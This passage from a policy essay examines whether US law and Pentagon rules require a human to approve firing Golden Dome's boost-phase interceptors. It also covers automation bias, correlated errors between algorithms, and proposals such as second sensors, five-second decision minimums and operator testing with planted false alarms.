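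The error rates do not transfer to missile defence, because they depend on how often the machine is wrong. In the simulated cockpit, most prompts were correct, so the students learned that following them usually worked. For a missile-defence crew in peacetime, every alarm outside an exercise would probably be false, so the crew might learn to dismiss alarms, including a real one. If the computers raised no alarms for years, the crew's habits would come only from exercises, in which every alarm represented a real attack.

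## What do today's rules and the Golden Dome programme require of the human?

Section 224 seems to be the only American rule that requires a person to decide before interceptors fire at a missile in its boost phase. The Pentagon's general policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a commander could exercise that judgment hours before the weapon fires. No current rule requires the decision-maker to have independent information about the attack. The officials who run Golden Dome have talked publicly about automating its command network, but much less about who would approve firing the interceptors.

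### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

In November 2012, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Carter, a physicist, had written in 1984 that a missile defence would leave no more than a minute for human decision. The latest public version of the directive dates from January 2023. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original, calls it the first major update. The directive binds the department but is not a statute, so a Secretary of Defense can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

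Its central rule, in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, is that designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" by the people who command or operate a weapon. The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined, but it does sort weapons by how much they do alone. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches its categories to the more familiar "loop" terms:

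- A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. This is roughly a human in the loop.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. This is closest to a human on the loop.
- Any other autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further action by an operator.

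The directive permits all of these. Senior officials must usually approve an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the armed forces field it. A supervised weapon can skip that review if it defends a crewed ship or vehicle, or a base with people in it, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These attacks are too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each shot. The exemption covers only local defence against objects such as missiles. Aegis in its automatic mode is an example.

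Orbiting interceptors that guard a whole country would probably not qualify, because they would be defending more than a base. Under the directive, the Pentagon could still give them an automatic mode if the senior officials approved it. Section 224 has no such approval procedure, and because it is a statute, it overrides the directive. An official who consulted only the directive could therefore approve a command system that Congress has forbidden any agency to develop.

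The directive would also treat a standing order differently from an order given during an attack. If a commander releases the interceptors 60 seconds after a mass launch, the weapon would be semi-autonomous, because the commander has arguably selected a specific group of targets, like the "particular flight of enemy aircraft" in the directive's example. The weapon would be autonomous if the commander authorised the computers on Monday to attack any missile they detect that week, because the commander would not have selected a specific target or group of targets.

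The boundary between the two is uncertain. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. Interceptors would raise a similar question if a missile left the same silo field a minute after the commander's order.

### What the directive gives the operator

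The directive requires a weapon's controls to be readily understandable to trained operators, to give feedback on the system's status and to include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Aegis displays of 1988, which left altitude off the large screens, might have fallen short of the first requirement. A clear display can still be wrong, as the missile symbol that the Patriot crew saw in 2003 was.

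A weapon must also demonstrate its performance and reliability "under realistic conditions", as the Department of Defense put it when announcing the 2023 version. Parnas and the Eastport group agreed that nobody could run such a test of a national missile defence short of a war. The Pentagon could test single interceptors or use a less demanding definition of "realistic", but the operator would still not know how often the whole system errs in a crisis.

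Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive's wording as ambiguous and calls for a national law and an international treaty. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. That is a fair defence of a rule that has to cover everything from torpedoes to drones. In boost-phase defence, however, if the time available helps determine how much judgment is appropriate, a designer can cite the shortage of time as a reason to require very little.

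### A revision in progress

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Congress may learn of one before the public does, because a 2023 law requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change.

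Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It does not use the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions "human oversight" only in a complaint that competitors disregard it. Its standard suits a system that runs for hours under supervision. But an operator who watched an interceptor leave its satellite would have perhaps two minutes to correct a mistake, and would learn the outcome too late to change it.

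A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026).

In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official told the news outlet NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that the department maintains this in Directive 3000.09. This is wrong about the directive, which defines autonomous weapons as those that need no operator to choose the target. The official may be right about practice, since Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous weapons for attack, though the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so.

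AI suppliers may not be able to impose their own requirement for human approval. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The June memorandum then required agencies to ensure that no supplier could prevent the use of an AI system the armed forces depend on. Any dependable requirement for human approval will therefore have to come from the government.

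### What Congress has added

Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 states Congress's policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. It concerns the last steps between a President's order and a nuclear strike, whereas section 224 concerns the order to shoot down an incoming missile. Section 1638 is only a statement of policy and prohibits no particular system.

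The act for fiscal 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. The Institute for Law & AI singles out one that creates a steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI and another that requires a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses. Neither provision specifies who must approve the firing of a weapon.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026. Its draft for fiscal 2027 would write the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and make the phrase more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon's test office would check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

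The requirement for monitoring data comes closer than any existing rule to a right to check the machine. How close it comes depends on what counts as "adequate". A contractor could supply full data on tracks, confidence levels and satellite health, but only from the defence system's own sensors. The operator could then see that the system was running as designed but still be unable to tell a missile from sunlight on a cloud. The records of targeting logic would mainly help investigators afterwards, as the Aegis tapes did in 1988.

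The draft would also require the Pentagon to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This might do more for operators in the long run because, unlike inquiries into disasters, it would begin to show how often operators catch a machine's errors, and how.

Several senators shaped this text, including the Arizona Democrat Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his provision, which would keep humans in authority over lethal force. NOTUS points out that the bill still contains no explanation of what human judgment would involve in practice. The House bill has less on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association, and Congress was still working on the final act at the start of December 2026.

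The Senate draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties proposed such a ban in 2023. The draft's ban would not apply to Golden Dome's interceptors unless they carried nuclear warheads.

International commitments on human control are also limited to nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement is a treaty, and neither covers the release of non-nuclear interceptors. The word "informing" could cover the missile warnings a President would rely on, and those warnings may come from the same satellites that Golden Dome uses.

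| Rule | What it covers | Must a person decide to fire? | Must that person be able to check the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 224 (1987) | Development of command systems for boost-phase and post-boost defence | Yes | No |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Pentagon weapons with autonomous functions | Not for each attack; "appropriate" judgment may come in advance | In part: clear controls and feedback on the system's status |
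| Section 1638 (2024) | Carrying out presidential decisions on nuclear weapons | Yes, as a policy | No |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | Yes, but without legal force | No |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | AI for national security | No | In part: ability to monitor and correct |
| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Same standard as the directive, plus a ban on AI decisions to use nuclear weapons | In part: adequate monitoring data |

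### Golden Dome in 2026

Trump started Golden Dome with an order of 27 January 2025, which called for large numbers of orbiting interceptors able to strike in the boost phase. The order contains nothing about who would release them.

By August 2026, Golden Dome's director, General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, had reported two successful tests and contracts for interceptors, radars and data networks. He had committed about 90 per cent of the roughly $24 billion that Congress provided in 2025. But the White House had placed about 97 per cent of its $17.5 billion request for 2027 in a separate budget measure that lawmakers were reluctant to take up. Guetlein told a conference that without that money "there is no Golden Dome", according to Defense One's *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (2026). Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst, thought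 Congress would find the money elsewhere.

The orbiting interceptors are the least certain part of the programme. Guetlein told a House subcommittee in April that "we will not go into production" if industry could not build them affordably and in quantity. In August he had seen nothing from industry to change his mind on cost, though he was impressed with the competing companies and expected them to go on to build hardware for orbit. If the Pentagon drops these interceptors, section 224 may have little left to govern, but it already applies to planning and development.

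### What officials have said about the human

Guetlein's fullest public account of the programme is probably his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026). He estimates the total cost at about $185 billion through 2035 and describes a coalition of companies that is building the command and control system. He does not mention AI or human approval for firing.

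He does write that Golden Dome will "expand decision space". This probably refers to the President, who would have more time to consider retaliation if the shield stopped the first missiles. The person who releases the interceptors would not necessarily have more time. A quicker release makes the shield more effective, so cutting the operator's time by seconds could give the President extra minutes.

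Marcia Holmes, Golden Dome's deputy director, listed an automated network to link "sensors to shooters" among the programme's aims (Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026)). At an industry day in August 2025, officials showed slides in which AI would help connect sensors with interceptors and speed up the detection and tracking of threats (Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025)). None of this conflicts with section 224, which allows machines to do everything up to the order to fire.

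The Pentagon has released no detailed design for Golden Dome and forbade officials to discuss it at a conference in 2025, so these statements are not enough to conclude that it means to leave people out. However, Golden Dome's leaders do not seem to have published a promise comparable to the one General Abrahamson gave a senator in 1987, that "man" would make the final decision.

The chain of command is a little clearer. General Gregory Guillot, who heads both NORAD and the US Northern Command, has set up Joint Task Force Gold to operate the future defences, according to the Department of War's *Golden Dome Will Protect Homeland, Provide Layered Defense, Leaders Say* (2026). NORAD warns of attacks on North America, so Guillot leads both the organisation that would judge whether an attack had begun and the one that would respond. Hart and Goldwater recommended in 1980 that these two jobs stay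 separate. Guillot's staffs may well keep them apart, but both staffs would report to him.

### "The weak point in the loop"

Some people outside the government have been blunter. At a web event in August 2025, Patrick Biltgen, a vice president at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, said that "the human is the weak point in the loop" and that some scenarios might need a "full auto mode", according to SpaceNews' *Pentagon's Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025). He also complained that nobody had defined whether Golden Dome was meant to protect the American homeland, serve forces in the field or stop hypersonic weapons over the ocean. A few weeks later Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, went further. In her view, machines must make the decisions without human input because the timelines are short, as Sherman (2025) reports in *Golden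 Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*.

Biltgen's employer, Booz Allen, has a commercial interest in this view. Its *Brilliant Swarms* advertises a constellation of satellites that would autonomously detect, track and intercept missiles before they release their warheads. Chomsky reports in *Booz Allen Hamilton wins contract to develop Space-Based Interceptor prototype* that the Space Force has since given the company an agreement to develop a prototype interceptor. Section 224 would bar the Space Force from paying for a command system with a full auto mode for boost-phase defence.

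The time pressure is real, whoever points it out. But Biltgen assumes that the human mainly adds delay. That is true of an operator who approves everything, but one who sometimes stops a false launch also does some good. Nobody, including Biltgen, has data on how often that would happen.

### Should the law require approval?

Michael Horowitz was responsible for updating the directive at the Pentagon in 2022, and he co-wrote the aircraft-identification study of automation bias. He trusts the armed forces to prefer reliable weapons, but he still wants Congress to act. He told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by enshrining "the centrality of the human" in decisions about force. Section 224 shows the advantage of a statute. It has outlasted SDI and several changes of policy, whereas a President could have the directive rewritten with a one-paragraph order.

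Other supporters make a moral case. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, argues that lethal decisions require a conscience, and Gallego fears that war becomes easier when no person has to decide to kill. These arguments are weaker for an interceptor aimed at an unmanned missile, though they would apply if the computers mistook a crewed rocket for an attack.

Approval alone does not prevent such mistakes. NOTUS recounts that American forces struck a girls' school early in the 2026 war with Iran because reportedly outdated data labelled it a military site. If a person approved that target, as Pentagon policy would require, the approval process did not catch the error.

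Another objection is that "loop" language misdescribes how people authorise force. Before a system fires, officials write the rules of engagement, a commander puts the system on alert in a certain area, and an operator chooses its mode. "Human in the loop" refers only to the last approval. A force with careful rules and automatic firing might use more human judgment than one with poor rules and an exhausted officer giving final approval.

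The labels can also describe a procedure more than a machine. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, markets as having an operator on the loop. In 2023 the company's chief executive said the operator still made the final decision on whether to attack, which would make the operator a human in the loop. An officer could switch from one arrangement to the other by changing an instruction. Section 224 largely avoids this problem because it restricts what a command system "would permit", whatever the instructions are.

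The objection fairly describes most military force, but it is less convincing as a reason to do without a human decision during the attack, because the people who write rules in advance cannot know whether a particular alarm will be false. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* describes a related problem in military space operations, where software already takes milliseconds to apply rules that people wrote months earlier, and no accountable person can reconstruct the decision until after it has taken effect. The essay calls for ways to audit such decisions, which would help to improve the rules but could not call back an interceptor that had already been launched.

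CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes that the Pentagon treat the software that connects sensors to weapons as a weapon system. This would close a gap in the directive, which concentrates on weapons. In missile defence, an interceptor that launches only when ordered could count as semi-autonomous even if software had effectively made the decision. Congress took a better approach in 1987, when it regulated the command system rather than the interceptor.

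Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, opposes autonomous weapons in close ground combat but accepts that they may work in "structured airspace", where there is less clutter to confuse a sensor. The airliner over the Gulf and the Tornado over Kuwait suggest that this exception is too broad. There was little clutter around either aircraft, and the difficulty was identifying it and judging its crew's intentions.

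Ramos's own experience also complicates the case for approval. As a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team had all indicated the enemy's position. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. The Senate draft would similarly require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Ramos had several sources and time to weigh them, so it made sense for him to accept the blame. A missile-defence operator with one display and a few seconds could be just as responsible in law for an error they had no means of detecting.

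## What would let an operator judge independently?

To judge a computer's warning independently, an operator needs other evidence, time to use it, the skill to interpret it and the freedom to refuse. Training and legal protection can provide some of the skill and freedom before an attack, without taking up time during it. Evidence is the hardest to provide in the boost phase, because a second source must report within seconds and not share the first one's faults. None of the four makes up for the lack of another. For example, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little to go on except the symbol on their display, so extra time alone would probably not have helped them.

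### A second sensor and unprocessed data

A second sensor helps most if it detects launches by a different physical signal and has its own computers. Using ground radar as that second sensor, an approach called dual phenomenology, is too slow for the boost phase. Airborne radar could help only against launch sites near a coast, such as North Korea's.

Elsewhere, the practical choice is probably a second infrared satellite that views the same place from another direction. A cloud reflects sunlight strongly only in certain directions, so a flash that causes a false alarm on one satellite may be invisible to the other, whereas both would detect a burning engine. The second satellite also needs separate software, since an error in a shared program would produce two matching false reports. The American Physical Society similarly notes that firing several interceptors at one warhead does not help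 if they share a design flaw.

Requiring two unrelated sensors to agree before anyone fires would take more satellites and ground stations, and the defence would miss more attacks. If each sensor detects 99 per cent of launches, the defence will respond to 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent, which roughly doubles the number of missed launches.

Showing the operator the sensor's footage before a computer has labelled anything in it would cost less. People and machines tend to make mistakes on different images. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike those that vision models usually learn from, reports an error overlap between people and models of 0.15 to 0.45, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. A trained operator might therefore catch some of the computer's mistakes, for example by noticing that a bright patch does not climb. But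 the comparison did not involve infrared footage of missiles, and an operator could watch only a few launches at once.

### Why two algorithms may fail together

A second algorithm can analyse the same data in almost no time and is becoming cheap to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that several independent versions of a program used to cost several times as much as one, but that AI has greatly reduced the cost of writing them. However, separately written programs often make the same mistakes.

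Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, showed this in 1984 with a small missile-defence problem. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of a million tests. Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected from their failure rates if they had failed independently. Some students made the same mistake of forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

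Programs that learn from data can also fail together because they learn from the same examples. Real launches of foreign long-range missiles are rare, so rival developers would probably have to use many of the same recordings and simulations. If the footage contains many rocket launches but no low sun on a particular kind of cloud, two algorithms may both learn to classify a sudden bright source as a launch, even if different companies built them. A wrong label in the footage would also cause errors in both.

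Most recent measurements of shared errors come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies made them, so better models will not necessarily be more independent.

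Adding more models does not help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and calculated how many independent votes they were worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more similar models could not raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

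Vision models are closer to a launch detector. According to *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), a vision model that locates objects in an image repeats 64 to 83 per cent of its errors on a second run, so a different model is a better check. *HiBug2* (2025) compared the groups of images on which models did worst. The worst tenth overlapped by 86 per cent among four models that located objects, but by only 31 per cent among three that classified images. Some images seem to be hard for every model, whatever data it was trained on.

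Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two checkers both accept the same false claim:

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The p's are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The correlation between the models' answers averaged about 0.25, and up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their internal readings of the claims but had little effect on how often both were wrong.

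Correlation matters even more when errors are rare, as a launch detector's should be. Suppose two algorithms each raise a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of quiet periods. If their errors were independent, the second would confirm one in a thousand of the first's false alarms. With a correlation of 0.25, it would confirm about a quarter of them. In the earlier example of an alarm on a quiet day, a second alarm from an independent algorithm would raise the chance of attack from 9 to 99 per cent, while one from the correlated algorithm would raise it to about 28 per cent. Launch detectors may have a different correlation from language models, so a programme would need to measure it before telling operators how much more confident they should be when their algorithms agree.

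### Five seconds by law

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule but would have to notify Congress. Section 224 sets no minimum time, so such a rule could fill that gap.

ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* bases the figure mainly on studies of drivers who retake control of an automated car. Drivers need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the situation. Their understanding improves up to about seven seconds, after which extra time adds little. For an upper limit, ARI cites research in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made it much harder to identify friendly forces in combat.

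These studies apply only loosely to missile defence. A driver who retakes the wheel can immediately get independent information by looking at the road, but a missile-defence operator may have only the display of the machine they are meant to check. The driving studies therefore suggest how long people need to use good evidence, not that five seconds would help an operator who has none. The combat research is about outdated information rather than time to think. ARI accepts that five seconds would not guarantee meaningful oversight and that operators also need training and well-designed displays.

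The proposal also exempts time-critical defensive systems, such as those for "other inbound intercepts". A missile heading for an American city is inbound from the moment it leaves its silo, so the exemption would probably cover boost-phase defence. It might even have covered the Tornado shooting, which ARI uses to argue for the rule, because the Patriot crew thought they were firing at an incoming missile.

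Without the exemption, five seconds would just fit the SDI timeline, in which the commander might have had 8 to 13 of the 28 seconds left after tracking. Adding five seconds to an otherwise automatic defence against the Hwasong-18 would cut the interceptor's flight time from 120 seconds to 115. By the inverse-square formula, the defence would then need about 9% more interceptors ((120/115)² ≈ 1.09). Against ten such missiles, that would add about 1,400 to the 16,000 interceptors that the American Physical Society estimates.

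### Learning when to disagree

One way to protect an operator's judgment is to have them give their own answer before they see the computer's. This probably helps explain why the West Point cadets followed wrong advice much less often than the students in the simulated cockpit. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, specialists who had assessed the same tissue samples alone two weeks earlier let wrong advice overturn a correct judgment at a rate of about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

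Committing to an answer first can also make people reject good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42 per cent. The analysis had only 27 participants, but the effect held after allowing for whether the AI was right. In the medical trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent and those who gave their own first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Deciding first is therefore most useful when the operator has evidence worth weighing against the computer's.

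Practice with deliberately wrong advice might teach operators to recognise the machine's mistakes, but direct evidence for this is hard to find. Training did reduce errors of commission in one of Skitka's experiments, but the students learned about such errors in general, not about a particular machine's faults. Ordinary experience may take a long time to help. In the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, moderately experienced radiologists were right about 25 per cent of the time when the suggestion was wrong, hardly better than beginners at 20 per cent. Practice would mainly take up exercise time, and too many false alarms could teach crews to dismiss real ones.

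Operators also need to know what their own controls do. According to ARI, the Army responded to the Tornado shooting by keeping Patriot launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before firing. If ARI's account is right, that step, meant to prevent mistaken launches, caused the second fatal Patriot shooting of the war. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, and either did not know or forgot that this would automatically begin an engagement.

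Explanations and displayed confidence are easier to add but less dependable. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. Visual explanations helped only slightly, and people still tended to follow wrong advice. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average benefit from either explanations or displayed confidence. A confidence figure also comes from the same machine the operator is trying to check, so if the algorithm can't distinguish sunlight on a cloud from a launch, it may report a false launch with 99 per cent confidence.

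### Who pays for a refusal?

Operators have a personal reason to approve firing, whatever they believe about the alarm. If they approve and the alarm is false, they can say that the computer recommended it, but if they refuse and are wrong, a city may be destroyed.

Suppose an officer expects a hundred times as much blame for missing a real attack as for firing at a false alarm. To protect their career, they should approve firing whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. That threshold may be reasonable on a quiet day, if a mistake would waste only interceptors, but it would be far too low in a crisis in which a mistaken launch could start a war.

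Commanders could promise in their orders that nobody will be punished for a reasoned refusal, even if it turns out to be wrong. They could also investigate wrong approvals in exercises as seriously as wrong refusals. The promise would add no delay during an attack, though it might protect some careless officers. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether missile crews would believe the promise.

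People may find it easier to overrule a machine than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that when the first opinion was wrong, the odds that a second radiologist would overturn it were about twice as high if it came from an AI as if it came from a person. The AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Still, an operator could find a computer's recommendation harder to refuse if a general has endorsed it.

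Blame should also depend on what the operator could have known. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, when a system acts faster than people can review it, the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". An operator who formally approves an attack but has no means of checking it could be in a similar position. The officials who chose the sensors and the time limit would then deserve more of the blame, and knowing this beforehand might lead them to give operators better evidence.

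### What fits into 28 seconds?

| Condition | Remedy | Feasible in a 28-second decision? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Second sensor with separate processing | Partly | Another infrared satellite or airborne radar may report in time, but ground radar cannot |
| Evidence | Unprocessed footage | Partly | A person could check a few launches, but not hundreds |
| Evidence | Second algorithm | Feasible | It is fast, but agreement may add little |
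| Time | Five-second minimum | Feasible | It would just fit after tracking, but the proposal probably exempts this case |
| Skill | Deciding before seeing the advice | Partly | The computer could point to a place on the screen and withhold its classification for a few seconds |
| Skill | Practice with wrong advice | Feasible | Crews would do it beforehand |
| Skill | Displayed confidence | Feasible | One number is quick to read, but it may be wrong |
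| Skill | Detailed explanations | Not feasible | There is no time to read and test them |
| Freedom | Protection for reasoned refusals | Feasible | Commanders can promise it in advance |

### Limits set before the attack

Officials could also exercise judgment earlier, by limiting when, where and for how long the system may fire. During a crisis, for example, a President might authorize the system for 12 hours, to fire only at missiles from one country and use no more than 50 interceptors. Officials could take days to set these limits, and could consult intelligence agencies and allies.

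They could also settle questions that no operator could answer in seconds. The American Physical Society points out that an interceptor might stop a missile without destroying its warhead, which could then fall short and explode in China, Russia or Canada. Whether to accept that risk is a political decision that does not depend on the details of a particular alarm.

The Modern War Institute essay recommends enforcing limits through a mechanism outside the AI system, preferably with hardware the system does not control. An enemy who fooled the AI would then not automatically get past the limits. The essay also proposes that a system cancel a high-stakes action if approval does not arrive in time. This fits section 224, under which silence does not count as approval. But on the better reading of that section, limits set in advance could only supplement a decision made during the attack, not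 replace it.

Limiting when the authority to fire is in force can exclude many false alarms. If it is in force for ten days a year and false alarms occur evenly through the year, about 97 per cent will fall outside those days. But the remaining ones will come during crises, when officers are most likely to believe an alarm and a mistake is most dangerous. The same limits would stop the defence from responding to an accidental launch on the other 355 days.

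Limits also cannot prevent a response to a false alarm that satisfies them. Several of the worst errors arose where officers expected a threat. Petrov's satellite indicated missiles from the United States, the Norwegian rocket rose near waters from which an American submarine might have fired, and the Iranian airliner took off from an airfield that fighters also used. A rule that allowed fire only at objects from suspicious places would have allowed it in all three cases, so somebody would still have had to judge the event itself.

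### Testing the operator with known false alarms

A programme could plant false alarms in exercises to test whether its operators judge independently. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes a similar test for AI users in general, measuring how often they correct deliberately flawed suggestions. For missile defence, examiners would also need to run realistic simulations of real attacks and measure how often operators refuse to launch interceptors. Otherwise, an operator who always refused would get a perfect score. A decision that comes too late to launch the interceptors should count as a refusal.

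The two approval rates determine how strongly an approval counts as evidence, as they did for the students in the simulated cockpit. The table applies this to the quiet-day alarm, and its last row is a possible pass mark.

| Operator | Approves real attacks | Approves false alarms | Weight of approval | Chance of attack after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 9% |
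| Refuses half at random | 50% | 50% | 1 | 9% |
| Behaves like the students in the simulated cockpit | 94% | 65% | 1.4 | 12.5% |
| Meets the pass mark | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 48% |

To be 95 per cent confident that a crew meets this pass mark, the examiners would need to see it refuse at least 29 false alarms and approve at least 59 simulated attacks without a mistake. Any mistake would mean more trials. The false alarms should include computer faults, fooled sensors and harmless rockets. Some should be hard to recognise, because real machines probably err more often on harder problems. The machine in the ship-steering experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results* was designed to do the same.

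The test equipment would have to be separate from the live warning system, because a test scenario on a live display caused the November 1979 alarm. Operators would therefore know they were in an exercise, though not which alarms were false, and might take more care than usual. Examiners could plant only the kinds of false alarm they had thought of.

Passing a test would not show that the whole system is safe. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical tests cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Much the same applies to a crew, since showing that it approves fewer than one in a thousand false alarms would take about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

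The examiners could learn more by repeating the exercise with comparable alarms and the second sensor switched off. If the crew did just as well without the sensor, they were either not using it or learning nothing from it. If the crew caught computer faults but approved every false satellite alarm caused by sunlight, more training would probably not help, and the programme would need to give them a better source of evidence.
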